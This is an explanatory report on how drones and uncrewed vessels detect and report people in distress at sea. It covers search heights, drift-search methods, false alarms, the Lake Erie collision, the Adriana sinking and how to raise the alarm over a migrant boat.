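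| Water covered by one pixel | Height | Width of view | Chance of detecting a person in view | Chance of finding the person in one glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 77 m | 64 m | Over 99% | 0.2% |
| 17 cm | 129 m | 107 m | 94% | 0.6% |
| 33 cm | 257 m | 213 m | 50% | 1.3% |
| 67 cm | 515 m | 427 m | 11% | 1.1% |

The best height for a single glance is about 300 metres, where the camera would detect only 37% of the people in view. That is too high for a drone searching in lines, because climbing increases the area it covers only in proportion to the width of its view, not the area of each picture. By the same formula, its best height is about 190 metres, where it detects roughly three in four people on each pass.

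All these heights are probably too high. A head is less than half as wide as the assumed target, so if only the head shows, the drone has to fly at less than half the height for the same chance of detection. Johnson's criteria also describe noticing that something is there, whereas Marques and colleagues cite a stricter rule of 5 by 5 pixels for picking out a human, which corresponds to the top row of the table. Even that rule applies only where people are the sole expected targets and false alarms are not a major concern. The heights are calculated, and real waves would lower them further.

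They also propose scoring a whole search by adding up, over time, the number of people not yet saved, and choosing the flight path that minimises the total. A planner that maximised the area covered per minute would fly high and fast and miss people. One that counted only the final number saved would value a rescue after five minutes the same as one after fifty, though hypothermia can kill within half an hour.

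### Searching for someone who drifts

When a crew notices that someone has fallen overboard, the search has a starting point, but the person drifts away from it. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident*, Angelis and Boukas (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark simulated a drone that takes off from the ship and chooses where to search on its own. They cite a cruise industry figure that only 28.2% of people who fell overboard between 2009 and 2019 survived.

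The drift model adds the current to the leeway, the push of the wind on a floating body. A person drifts downwind at about 1.9% of the wind speed and sideways at about 0.5%, with equal probability of going left or right. In a wind of 10 m/s and a current of 1 m/s, the wind moves someone about 230 metres in 20 minutes and the current moves them 1,200 metres. Predicting where the person will be therefore depends mostly on knowing the current.

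Nobody knows the wind and current exactly, so the drone needs an area to search. One way to find it is to simulate thousands of drifting people and see where they end up, but computing ten minutes of drift for 10,000 people took 99 seconds. Angelis and Boukas instead used an extended Kalman filter, which tracks only the most likely position and the uncertainty around it. Their method took 0.3 seconds, which makes it practical to run on the drone. The search area is an ellipse that moves and grows, and the filter updates it every second.

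They compared five ways of searching the ellipse:

- Zigzag: the drone starts at the nearest edge and crosses from side to side.
- Boustrophedon: it flies back and forth in parallel lines, like someone mowing a lawn.
- Spiral: it starts at the centre and works outwards, then returns to the centre and repeats.
- Probability-informed search: it always heads for the spot where the person is most likely to be.
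- Improved probability-informed search: it does the same, but plans its route so that it passes over promising water on the way and wastes less time on places it has already seen.

The two probability-informed methods update the probabilities after every look. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person is in one patch of sea, and the camera would detect 30% of people there. If the drone looks and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), or about 15%. The patch remains a candidate for another search, and the chance rises again later because the person may drift into it.

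Angelis and Boukas ran 69,120 simulations for each combination of search method and detector quality, with winds of 5 to 25 m/s and heights of 60 to 120 metres. They gave each method 30 minutes of battery and a speed of 20 m/s.

| Method | Found, with a 30% detector | Time in the air until half were found, with a 30% detector | Found in 5 m/s wind | Found in 25 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 52% | 657 s | 58% | 55% |
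| Boustrophedon | 49% | 695 s | 53% | 53% |
| Spiral | 77% | 267 s | 91% | 70% |
| Probability-informed | 69% | 338 s | 92% | 50% |
| Improved probability-informed | 80% | 230 s | 97% | 65% |

(The two wind columns average over detectors of 30%, 50% and 100%.)

Starting at the predicted centre matters more than covering the area neatly. The simple spiral performs nearly as well as the best method overall, and beats it in the strongest wind, when people have scattered furthest from that centre. An operator with little computing power could fly spirals with little loss in performance.

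The headline success rate of above 80%, claimed even for a drone that starts 20 minutes late, is an average over starts at 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes. The search area grows with time, so the rate for a 20-minute start alone is almost certainly lower than the average.

The weak detector is also stronger than it sounds, because its 30% is the chance of spotting a person in one frame, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. A drone at 60 metres keeps a person in view for about two and a half seconds. If the frames were independent, the risk of missing the person would fall to 3% after ten frames, which probably explains why a perfect detector raises the best method's success rate by only two percentage points. At sea, the frames are not independent, because fog or a breaking wave that hides someone in one frame probably hides them in the next.

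The simulation may also underestimate errors in the predicted drift, because it draws new random errors in wind and current at every time step and many of them cancel out. A real instrument may be wrong in the same direction all the time. If the ship's reading of the current is off by a steady 0.25 m/s, the person is 300 metres from the expected position after 20 minutes. In the strongest wind, 25 m/s, a drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s would go backwards if it tried to fly upwind.

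The simulated detector never raises a false alarm. If a real detector raised ten false alarms and the drone spent 30 seconds checking each, the checks would take five minutes, longer than the best method took to find half the people. The ranking of the five methods looks sound, but the percentages are best read as what a drone could achieve with good data and a clear view.

### False alarms

People in distress are rare compared with everything else that floats. Suppose that on a long voyage the survey boat's software examines 10,000 objects, such as buoys, birds, driftwood and odd-looking waves, and 2 of them are people. A good detector that flags 95% of people and 0.5% of everything else would flag, on average, 1.9 people and about 50 other objects, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be for people.

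In general, if a share *p* of objects are people, *s* is the share of people flagged and *f* is the share of other objects flagged, the share of alarms that are real is:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

So few of the alarms are real because people are rare among the objects detected. With 20 people among the 10,000 objects, 28% of the same detector's alarms would be real. An alarm on a known migrant route, or near a reported sinking, therefore deserves more trust than the same alarm elsewhere.

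A second look can greatly reduce false alarms, but it also increases the number of people missed. Suppose it confirms 90% of the people detected by the first look and wrongly confirms 2% of the other objects. That leaves an average of 1.7 people and 1 false alarm per voyage, so about 63% of confirmed alarms are real. Over a hundred such voyages with 200 people to find, the first look alone would miss 10 people, while requiring both looks to agree would miss 29.

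The calculation also assumes that the second look is independent of the first. If the same camera views the same seal again from the same distance, it will probably raise the same false alarm. If the second look wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms that reach it, only about 15% of the confirmed alarms would be real. A useful second look needs a different sensor, a closer position or a human observer.

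A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if each alarm is quick to check. The first look produces about 27 alarms for every real person. If the boat left its survey line for ten minutes each time, 52 alarms would take nearly nine hours. If a watchkeeper ashore looked at a ten-second clip of each, they would take about nine minutes. It therefore makes sense to show watchkeepers the alarms early and divert the boat only for those they cannot dismiss. However, a watchkeeper who has dismissed 26 birds in a row may dismiss the 27th alarm too quickly.

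Readers should check whether a manufacturer's false alarm rate is per object or per frame. A rate of 0.5% per object is manageable, but at 30 frames a second, 0.5% per frame would mean 540 false alarms an hour.

### The collision on Lake Erie

A collision on Lake Erie in August 2024 shows that an uncrewed vessel may detect very little, even when it hits someone. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government science agency, was collecting water samples with a SeaTrac SP-48, a surfboard-shaped craft less than 5 metres long. On the evening of 10 August, the craft was holding its position off Monroe, Michigan, in an area that recreational boats often cross. Schuler (2026) explains in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the craft returned to preset points whenever it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (46 metres), and that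 it could not assess nearby traffic or take avoiding action.

The uncrewed craft's remote pilot was working from home. The craft had cameras, but they were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). At about 19:12 a 45-foot (14-metre) motorboat ran over the craft at roughly 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck and left him with minor injuries, but the hull held. He stopped the engines and called a towing service himself.

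He had not seen the craft, and could hardly have been expected to. It showed about a foot of hull in three-foot waves, and investigators thought its fibreglass would return little radar echo. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that the motorboat had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down and nobody was monitoring the VHF radio. The Maritime Executive notes that the rules allow a boat of that size to run without AIS, radar or a chart plotter switched on.

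The people on the motorboat therefore depended on the pilot ashore, who had no picture, to notice them. The NTSB concluded that passive monitoring was insufficient there and that the craft effectively had no proper lookout.

NOAA also seems to have handled the aftermath poorly. On the Monday morning, about a day and a half after the collision, emergency crews went to a marina where the craft was still wedged under the motorboat. WTOL 11's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor* reports that fire, police and border agencies responded to what they first thought was unidentified surveillance equipment. NOAA then said that it owned the craft and that no injuries had been reported, but the NTSB later recorded one injury. NOAA's (2024) incident log shows that its response staff learned of the collision that Monday, while the Coast Guard was asking for details of the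 craft's lighting and collision avoidance system.

The law of the sea treaties do not apply to a lake, but US law similarly requires the person in charge of a vessel in a collision to help the people affected and identify the vessel. Whether the pilot met that duty depends on when they realised there had been a collision and whom they then contacted. Press coverage of the investigation concentrates on how hard the craft was to see. The NTSB's six recommendations, as Swanson lists them, cover national standards, visibility, testing and remote monitoring, but none sets out what an operator should do for people the craft has hit.

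A shock sensor would have helped here by alerting the pilot and switching on the cameras after any hard impact. The sensor, a telephone number painted on the hull and a standing instruction to call the Coast Guard would together cost very little compared with a craft worth $186,000.

### The Coast Guard's trial on the Great Lakes

The US Coast Guard tested six Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. These 33-foot (10-metre) vessels are driven mainly by the wind. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) lists their equipment as radar, AIS, weather instruments and an optical camera. Human pilots in control centres across three time zones steered them around the clock.

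Before the trial, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) said that the sensors would provide information on vessels in distress. It expected watchkeepers to learn normal traffic patterns, so that a boat drifting towards shoals would stand out. It also expected them to know the wind and waves around a capsized kayaker before a rescue boat left the pier.

The craft's weather reports may prove more valuable than their ability to find people in distress. The Great Lakes cover 94,000 square miles (243,000 km²). If each camera could recognise a small boat 2 km away in every direction, the six would together watch about 0.03% of the water at any moment. Radar and AIS reach further, but a kayak barely shows on radar and rarely carries AIS. Marine Technology News does not report how many emergencies the craft found, so the trial is not yet evidence that they find people. The Coast Guard plans another test period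 in spring 2027 and could then record how many boats in trouble passed within range and how many of them the pilots noticed.

### Whether a craft has to look

The rescue treaties set out a master's duties to people in distress, but not how hard an owner must look for them. The closest thing to a duty to look is Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing, and by all available means appropriate to the circumstances. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, states that uncrewed vessels must comply with the regulations in full, like any other craft. However, Swanson reports a study by a US Coast Guard officer who argued that uncrewed vessels fail to comply with the rules on keeping a watch.

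Rule 5 exists to prevent collisions, though, so it covers rescue only incidentally. A vessel that keeps a good lookout for things it might hit will also detect a dinghy in its path. It has much less reason to examine a faint warm spot 500 metres off to one side, and a swimmer poses no danger to it. The MASS Code leaves a similar gap, because its navigation chapter requires enough awareness for safe navigation and its search and rescue chapter sets no standard for detecting people.

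As written, V/33 gives owners an incentive to leave out thermal cameras, because the duty starts when a vessel receives information about people in distress, and a vessel without the cameras receives less of it. If two companies compete for the same survey contract, one might fit good cameras, find a dinghy and lose two days. The other might navigate with basic radar and AIS, pass the same dinghy in the dark without detecting it, and deliver on time without breaking V/33.

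An owner can get the same result from good cameras by adjusting the software. Raising the confidence needed for an alarm reduces false alarms, which is a legitimate aim, but it also reduces the number of people the boat reports. An outsider cannot tell which effect the owner intended. Owners can also have honest reasons for switching cameras off, such as saving power on a small solar-powered craft or satellite charges on a long voyage.

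An owner who removes a ship's crew also removes their sight and hearing, and decides how much of that to replace. The duty to rescue has never required a ship to search, and the law does not punish a tired officer who misses a swimmer in the dark, but a crew can see and hear whether or not the owner wants to pay for it. Halog's argument that the flag State owes due diligence is stronger for detection than for rescue equipment, because a camera costs far less than a way of lifting forty people out of the water, and many vessels already carry cameras.

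A flag State could use its conditions of approval to remove much of an owner's incentive to avoid detecting people in distress. It could require that the cameras fitted to an uncrewed vessel run whenever it is under way, unless the master logs an exception. It could also set the alarm threshold itself, or at least require the owner to record each change and the reason for it, including any increase made after a costly diversion.

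## Judging whether a boat is in distress

Once a watchkeeper has confirmed that a shape on the screen is a boat full of people, someone has to judge how much danger they are in. This is easy if they are already in the water, but much harder if their boat is overloaded and still moving.

The International Maritime Rescue Federation points out that SOLAS and the other main treaties do not define "distress" itself. They define a "distress phase", the most serious of three emergency phases that rescue coordination centres use to decide how to respond.

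### The three emergency phases

A centre must assign a phase as soon as it hears of a possible emergency. The table combines the Search and Rescue Convention's definitions and duties with the signs listed in Article 9 of EU Regulation 656/2014. The Regulation governs sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency.

| Phase | Meaning | Signs in the EU Regulation | What the centre must do |
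|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Doubt about the safety of a person or vessel | A person is missing, or a vessel is overdue or has failed to report as expected | Make inquiries, or move to the alert phase |
| Alert | Fear for their safety | Attempts at contact have failed, or something has impaired the vessel's "operating efficiency", but distress is not likely | Widen the inquiries, alert the rescue services and take whatever action the circumstances require |
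| Distress | Reasonable certainty of grave and imminent danger and a need for immediate help | Positive information that people are in danger, continued silence after wider inquiries, or impairment that makes distress likely | Carry out its rescue plan |

A centre can declare distress straight away if the first report is serious enough. The convention's original text listed the steps to take after that, and Shipping Position still reprints them. They include estimating how far the vessel might be from its reported position, telling its owner, and asking early for help from ships and aircraft outside the rescue service. The 1998 amendments replaced the list with an instruction to follow the centre's own plan.

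Article 9 requires a crew or pilot who finds a boat to report promptly once they have "reason to believe" that they are facing any of the three phases. They do not have to decide which phase it is, and doubt about the boat's safety is enough. While they wait for instructions, they must take all appropriate measures to keep the people safe.

### What to look for

Article 9 of the Regulation lists ten factors that crews and pilots must consider and report. The Regulation does not bind a commercial survey boat, but the list is a good checklist for any operator. An uncrewed vessel can observe only some of the factors with its own cameras.

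| Factor | What a camera can show | What needs contact | What needs outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help | Waving or flares | A call, or an answer to a question | Calls passed on by relatives, charities or another centre |
| Seaworthiness and the chance of arriving | Low sides, a lean, loss of speed | Leaks, engine trouble | Distance to port |
| Number of people for the type and condition of boat | People on deck, and sometimes heat from below | The total, including people below deck | Reports from earlier sightings |
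| Fuel, water and food | Very little | What is left | Time since departure |
| Qualified crew and command | Whether the boat holds a course | Who is steering, and their experience | Very little |
| Safety, navigation and communication equipment | Life jackets and rafts | Whether the radio and compass work | Whether the boat is transmitting its position |
| People in urgent need of medical help | Someone lying still | Symptoms and injuries | Reports from people in touch with the passengers |
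| Dead people aboard | Sometimes a body on deck | Confirmation | The same reports |
| Pregnant women or children | Small children, at close range | Confirmation | The same reports |
| Weather and sea | Present conditions | Very little | The forecast |

Many of the most serious facts, such as deaths and a lack of water, are hard to confirm without contacting the people on board. If software scores a boat only on what its camera detects, it will leave these facts blank, and an operator could easily take a blank to mean there is no problem.

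Under the Regulation, a request for help must not be the only factor in deciding whether a boat is in distress. If people refuse help, the unit that found them must tell the rescue coordination centre and follow its instructions. It must also keep watching the boat and do whatever is necessary for the safety of those aboard, without making matters worse. For an uncrewed vessel, that probably means staying far enough away that people don't crowd to one side of their boat to look at it.

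### The *Adriana*

On 14 June 2023 the *Adriana*, a fishing trawler carrying about 750 people from Libya towards Italy, sank in international waters off Pylos, Greece. More than 600 people died. Rescuers saved 104 people and recovered 82 bodies. The authorities had known about the boat for 15 hours before it sank.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, issued its *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies* in February 2024. The decision includes a timeline in Coordinated Universal Time, three hours behind Greek time. The time of the sinking comes from the Greek Ombudsman's later inquiry.

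| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:01, 13 June | Italy's rescue centre tells the Greek centre that 750 people are aboard, with reports of dead children. Frontex receives a copy. |
| 08:33 | Frontex redirects a surveillance aircraft to the boat. |
| 09:47–09:57 | The aircraft films the boat for ten minutes, then leaves because it is low on fuel. |
| 11:00 | The Greek coastguard makes contact with the boat. |
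| 12:35 and 15:00 | A coastguard helicopter observes it. |
| 16:35 | Frontex offers a drone. The Greek centre does not reply. |
| 18:50 | The Greek centre asks Frontex to send the drone to an overcrowded sailboat adrift off Crete. |
| 19:40 | A coastguard vessel reaches the *Adriana*. |
| 21:34 and 21:52 | Frontex offers the drone again and receives no reply. |
| About 23:00 | The *Adriana* sinks. |
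| 23:20 | Frontex directs the drone to the boat's last known position. |
| 04:05, 14 June | The drone arrives and finds nine boats and two helicopters carrying out a rescue. |

The aircraft's footage showed heavy overcrowding and no life jackets on the *Adriana*, but also a steady course and speed. The boat looked seaworthy to Frontex, and its staff concluded that there was no grave and imminent danger. A report by Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office records that they categorised the boat as a "non-distress case".

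The Greek coastguard did not raise the level of concern either. The Star's *Greek inquiry into 2023 migrant shipwreck finds coastguard breached maritime rules* (2025) quotes a source familiar with the Greek Ombudsman's report as saying that the case never moved from "monitoring" even to the alert phase. The article also says the inquiry found that the coastguard delayed a rescue while it waited for the boat to leave Greece's jurisdiction and continue to Italy. The coastguard maintained that the boat was seaworthy and that the people aboard had not asked for rescue, but survivors told Human Rights Watch (2023) and Amnesty International that they had asked for rescue and that there were corpses aboard.

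Each organisation could rely on another to make the judgment. Frontex had no internal rules on classifying emergencies because it held that only a rescue coordination centre could classify them. The Greek centre had the information and the authority to do so, but apparently never declared an emergency phase. A remote operator who reports a boat and assumes the centre has classified it could make the same mistake.

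Frontex also had a rule that probably made it too cautious about broadcasting a Mayday relay, a radio call that alerts nearby ships to someone else's emergency. In deciding whether to broadcast one, staff could not consider information they couldn't verify themselves. Staff cannot confirm a report of dead children in a crowded hull from an aircraft, so the rule excluded the most alarming evidence about the *Adriana*. Yet Article 9 requires crews and pilots to consider all relevant information.

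Frontex had some reason to send the drone to Crete, since the sailboat there also became the subject of a rescue operation. But Frontex thought the sailboat was "floating properly", and the *Adriana* was carrying about 750 people. The drone might not have saved them even if Frontex had sent it to the *Adriana* immediately after take-off at 18:45. It took nearly five hours to get from Crete to the *Adriana*'s last position, perhaps by an indirect route, so it might have arrived only around the time of the sinking. But it could have filmed the end of the voyage or the start of the rescue.

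That footage would have mattered to the investigation. Some survivors allege that the coastguard vessel capsized the *Adriana* on its third attempt to attach a tow line (The Maritime Executive, 2025). The coastguard denies trying to tow it. The Greek Ombudsman states in *The Ombudsman's Report on the Pylos Shipwreck* (2025) that investigators did not receive the data from the captain's phone. The coastguard also said that its vessel's cameras were out of order, and admitted that it had not recorded the captain's conversations with its operations centre.

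### The inquiries and the criminal case

The European Ombudsman found that Frontex had broken no rules. Frontex had passed on what it knew, offered its aircraft and followed the Greek centre's instructions. This finding concerns procedure and does not establish that the *Adriana* was safe, because the Ombudsman disclaimed technical expertise in maritime emergencies. The Ombudsman criticised Frontex for its inadequate guidance and for having no fundamental rights monitor in the control room on the day, and called for published guidelines that also cover unofficial reports from charities. The Ombudsman also suggested that Frontex consider suspending its work with Greece and publicly explain its decision.

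The Greek Ombudsman's inquiry began in November 2023, after the coastguard refused to open a disciplinary investigation, and gathered about 5,000 pages of evidence. The Ombudsman found clear indications that eight senior officers were culpable for exposing the people aboard to danger. The shipping ministry rejected the findings as "arbitrary conclusions", according to The Press Project's *Ministry of Maritime Affairs condemns Ombudsman’s Pylos Shipwreck report*.

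Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 17 members of the coastguard in May 2025. Survivors appealed against the decision to drop the case against four other senior officers, including the coastguard's current chief, and a higher prosecutor ordered charges against them too. According to Refugee Support Aegean's *Pylos shipwreck* (2025), a statement by groups representing survivors and victims, the offences in the case of the four include negligent manslaughter and exposing people to danger by failing in a legal obligation to rescue them.

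Disciplinary action has been slower. In November 2025 the Greek state's legal council confirmed that disciplinary jurisdiction existed, and the minister later accepted its opinion. But To Vima reported in 2026 that no proceedings had started and that the ministry had not answered the Ombudsman's letter of 27 March. There had still been no trial by the third anniversary in June, according to a party statement carried by Simits (2026), in *Communist Party*.

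### When distress begins

Some civil society organisations told the European Ombudsman that overcrowding and a lack of life-saving equipment were enough to put the *Adriana* in distress when Frontex filmed it. Their argument implies that such a boat is in distress from departure, because it is just as overcrowded when it leaves the beach. The Greek coastguard's defence implies that a boat under way is not in distress if nobody aboard asks for help. Frontex did not require a request for help, but it gave great weight to whether a boat was moving steadily.

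The Regulation supports neither position fully. It does not allow a centre to treat silence as decisive. People may stay silent because they have no radio or fear that rescuers will send them back. Overcrowding is one of ten factors, and the centre has to weigh it against the type and condition of the boat.

Steady movement is weak evidence of safety. In February 2023 a Frontex aircraft filmed another migrant boat approaching Italy. Its thermal camera detected considerable heat from below deck, but Frontex did not treat the boat as a potential emergency because it was holding its course and speed and looked seaworthy. Strong winds forced the aircraft to turn back, and the boat was wrecked near Crotone, killing an estimated 100 people. The two wrecks show that an overloaded boat can look stable a few hours before it is lost. They cannot show how often such judgments are wrong, because boats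 that looked the same and arrived safely are not investigated.

The disagreement comes partly from the words "reasonable certainty" and "imminent". The certainty has to concern the danger, and an observer can be certain that people are in grave danger without being certain that their boat will sink. Whether danger is imminent should also depend on how far away help is. If the nearest ship is three hours away, people on a boat that may capsize within that time need the ship to set out now. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer noted that the agency had sometimes been closer to this view in practice, using "imminent danger" to cover cases of significant uncertainty in which people were likely to die within hours.

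A rescue coordination centre can treat every overloaded boat as in distress and still rank the boats within the distress phase. This answers the strongest practical objection, which is that putting twelve boats in the same category does not help a centre with one rescue ship decide where to send it. A shortage of ships is also no reason to put a boat in a lower category, because it does not make the boat any safer.

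The European Court of Human Rights has concentrated on how authorities respond. In *Safi and Others v Greece*, a 2022 judgment about a sinking off Farmakonisi in 2014, the Court asked whether the authorities' efforts had "focused sufficiently and appropriately on the lives" at risk. This test makes it hard for a State to defend inaction by pointing to the phase it had chosen, though it does not fix when distress begins. In a trial over the *Adriana*, a Greek court would probably have to examine what the officers should have recognised, and when.

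On the available evidence, an overcrowded boat without life jackets and far from help belongs at least in the alert phase from the first sighting. Any further sign of danger, such as a worsening forecast, should move it to the distress phase. The *Adriana* met this standard for distress at 08:01, when the Greek centre received the report of dead children.

### A wooden boat in a rising sea

Suppose the survey boat's camera shows a 12-metre wooden boat making 4 knots with 80 people on deck. Nobody is waving, and nobody appears to have a life jacket. The nearest port is 40 nautical miles (74 km) ahead. The waves are half a metre high and forecast to reach 1.5 metres in six hours.

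At 4 knots, the boat needs ten hours to reach port. When the waves reach 1.5 metres, it will still have 16 nautical miles, or four hours, to go. The operator cannot tell this from the camera alone but can work it out in a minute with a chart and a forecast.

The load matters as well. Eighty people at 75 kg each weigh 6 tonnes. If the boat is 3.5 metres wide and its outline at the waterline covers about 29 square metres, their weight pushes it about 20 cm deeper into the water. A more serious problem is that the passengers can move. For small angles, the lean when people shift sideways is:

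tan(angle) = (weight moved × distance) / (total weight × metacentric height)

A boat on a steady course can fill within a minute or so, without first slowing down or calling for help. As an example with assumed dimensions, take a loaded boat that weighs 14 tonnes and has a metacentric height (a measure of how strongly the hull rights itself) of 0.8 metres. If 40 people move one metre to the same side, perhaps because they have seen a ship, the boat leans about 15 degrees and its low side drops by 47 cm. If that side was only half a metre above the water, almost any wave will then come aboard.

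The operator doesn't know about the fuel, the water, the crew or anyone's health, but the overloading and the forecast make distress likely before the boat reaches port. That is enough for the distress phase under the EU wording, though a cautious centre might choose the alert phase for now. In either case, the operator should report the boat immediately and give the facts and the forecast so that the centre can judge for itself.

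### The cost of each error

An operator could instead wait for certainty, and report the boat only when it stops, floods or capsizes. To compare this with reporting on reasonable suspicion, suppose that a rescue ship is three hours away. If it leaves when the operator first sees the boat, it arrives in time to save all 80 people. If it leaves only when they are in the water, 10 survive. Each unnecessary trip costs six hours of the ship's time. For 100 such boats, the results depend on how many would sink without help:

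| Share of boats that would sink | Extra deaths from waiting for certainty | Unnecessary trips from acting on suspicion | Ship time spent on unnecessary trips per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 90 | 46 minutes |
| 1% | 70 | 99 | 8.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 7 | About 100 | 86 hours |

Even if only one boat in a hundred would sink, waiting for certainty is very hard to justify. The comparison flatters early action in one respect, because a rescue can itself capsize a crowded boat. It also exaggerates the cost, since a report on suspicion does not oblige the centre to send a ship. The centre can declare the alert phase, try to contact the boat and ask a passing vessel to look. (The figures leave out false alarms from the detection software, because the operator has already confirmed that there are people aboard.)

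Unnecessary reports waste fuel and time, and they can also put people at risk. A ship sent to one boat may be too far away to help another, and a centre that receives too many weak reports may become slow to act on them. An alert can also lead to an interception that the passengers would have wanted to avoid. These are good reasons to make reports precise and to rank them, but not to leave an overloaded boat with 80 people aboard unreported.

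## Raising the alarm over a migrant boat

Suppose the survey boat finds the overloaded wooden boat about 40 nautical miles south of the Italian island of Lampedusa, and the operator decides to report it. The alert has to bring help in time, and the rescue has to end in a place of safety. In these waters, even a prompt and accurate alert may not get the people to a place of safety, because the vessel that answers may be a Libyan patrol boat that takes all 80 of them back to detention.

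### What to put in the message

| Item | What to send | For the wooden boat |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the boat is (not the craft that saw it), and the likely error | 34°50′ N, 12°36′ E, within 200 metres |
| Time | When the camera saw it, in Coordinated Universal Time | 13:20 |
| Movement | Course and speed, or the drift if the engine has stopped | North at 4 knots |
| People | The number, and whether it is a count or an estimate | About 80 on deck, unknown below |
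| Condition | Type of boat, height of the sides, engine, life jackets, calls for help | 12 metres, wooden, low sides, no life jackets visible, no call |
| Outlook | Forecast and time to port | Waves rising to 1.5 metres in six hours; ten hours from port |
| Images | A few still pictures with the time on them | One from each side and one close-up |
| Sender | A telephone number, what the craft can do and how long it can stay | Can film and relay messages; cannot take people aboard |

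The message should state the time zone, because confusing Greek summer time with universal time, a three-hour difference, misplaces a boat moving at 4 knots by 12 nautical miles. It should also mark which facts come from the camera and which from relatives or charities, so that the centre can use both.

Rescuers also need a boat's course and speed, but they do not always get them. On 5 July 2025 a drone working for Frontex flew over a boat with about 40 people aboard, and a Mayday relay went out on VHF channel 16, the radio channel for distress calls, without the boat's course or speed. The same thing happened on 12 July with a boat carrying about 75 people. On both days an aircraft belonging to the rescue charity Sea-Watch asked for this information over the radio and got no answer, according to *Frontex withholds details about people in distress* (2026). The rescue ship *Solidaire* set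 off for the first boat and the *Ocean Viking* for the second, but the Libyan coastguard reached both boats before they did and took the people back to Libya.

Frontex gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It told a member of the European Parliament that a Mayday relay always includes course and speed, unless staff can't determine them reliably or the case isn't an emergency. It also said that neither figure is part of the standard information for a relay. Sea-Watch and the journalists suspect that the Libyans received the figures privately, but have not proved it.

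A rough calculation shows what the omission costs. Take a rescue ship 15 nautical miles away that makes 12 knots, and a migrant boat making 5. The ship needs an hour and a quarter, by which time the boat has moved about 6 nautical miles. Without a course, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square nautical miles. If the ship's crew can see 2 miles to each side, they need more than two and a half hours to search it. With the course known to within 10 degrees either way and the speed to within a knot, the area shrinks to about 5.5 square nautical miles, or seven minutes' searching. (A sensible captain would guess that the boat is heading north, so the real penalty is smaller. It could still decide who gets there first.)

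### Whom to call

The operator should first call the rescue coordination centre responsible for the region, which is Malta's if the boat is 40 nautical miles south of Lampedusa, and then send the same details in writing. The operator should also ask for a case number, the emergency phase and the name of the vessel being sent, because a centre that can supply all three has probably started work. The written message should be copied to neighbouring centres, including Rome in this example, since the nearest available ship may be under another country's control.

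Nearby ships also need to hear the alarm. VHF radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so their range depends on the height of both antennas. The maximum range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the antenna heights in metres. An antenna 3 metres up on the survey boat can reach a ship's antenna at 20 metres from about 26 km away, while a drone at 3,000 metres can reach the same ship from about 240 km. The survey boat's operator should therefore ask the centre to repeat the message by satellite, and needs a way to speak over the boat's radio from ashore.

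If the people are in distress, the right broadcast is a Mayday relay. If the boat is only in the alert phase, the operator can use the urgency signal, "pan-pan", to tell ships that someone's safety is at risk without declaring distress.

Sometimes no rescue centre answers. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights records a request that Malta urgently coordinate the rescue of 32 people who had been in distress for four days near a gas platform. An operator should send the broadcast and call all the centres at the same time, rather than wait for each reply before making the next call. If Malta has not replied within, say, five minutes, the operator can ask Rome to take the case and ask the flag State's centre to press both Malta and Rome. The survey boat should stay, send a new position every 15 minutes and log each attempt to make contact.

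Calling a second centre may also have legal consequences. In *The End of ‘Contactless Control’ or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Sissy Katsoni reads the Search and Rescue Convention as making the State whose centre first receives the call responsible until the survivors reach a place of safety. This reading goes further than the Convention's text, which gives the main responsibility for landing survivors to the government of the region where the rescue takes place. But a centre that knows about a boat can hardly drop the case because a neighbouring centre should be handling it.

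### Who might come

A merchant ship may answer the alarm, but its master then has to find a port that will accept the survivors. Charity ships take most of the people they rescue to Italy. A European coastguard would normally land the people it rescues in its own country.

Libyan patrols take the people they pick up to Libya. Libyan authorities picked up and returned 27,116 people in 2025, up from 21,762 in 2024, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. *Frontex withholds details about people in distress* estimates that Libyan forces intercepted about half of the people who attempted the crossing in 2025, while charity ships rescued about a tenth. In February 2026, two UN bodies documented abuses against migrants in Libya and called for a moratorium on returns there.

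Sometimes more than one vessel comes. Libyan authorities have increasingly used force against charity ships that ignore orders to stop a rescue or to bring survivors to Libya, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Search and rescue operations in the Central Mediterranean and fundamental rights* (2026). Thirteen charities formed an alliance called the Justice Fleet in November 2025. Sea-Watch's *Factsheet July–December 2025* records that they suspended communication with the Libyan rescue centre.

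### People already on board

Non-refoulement is the rule against returning people to a country where they face persecution, torture or similar harm. The leading case on how it applies at sea is *Hirsi Jamaa and Others v Italy*. On 6 May 2009 Italian vessels intercepted three boats with about 200 people aboard, 35 miles south of Lampedusa. The Italians moved the passengers onto military ships, took them on a ten-hour voyage to Tripoli without checking who they were, and handed them over to the Libyan authorities. Twenty-four of the passengers complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

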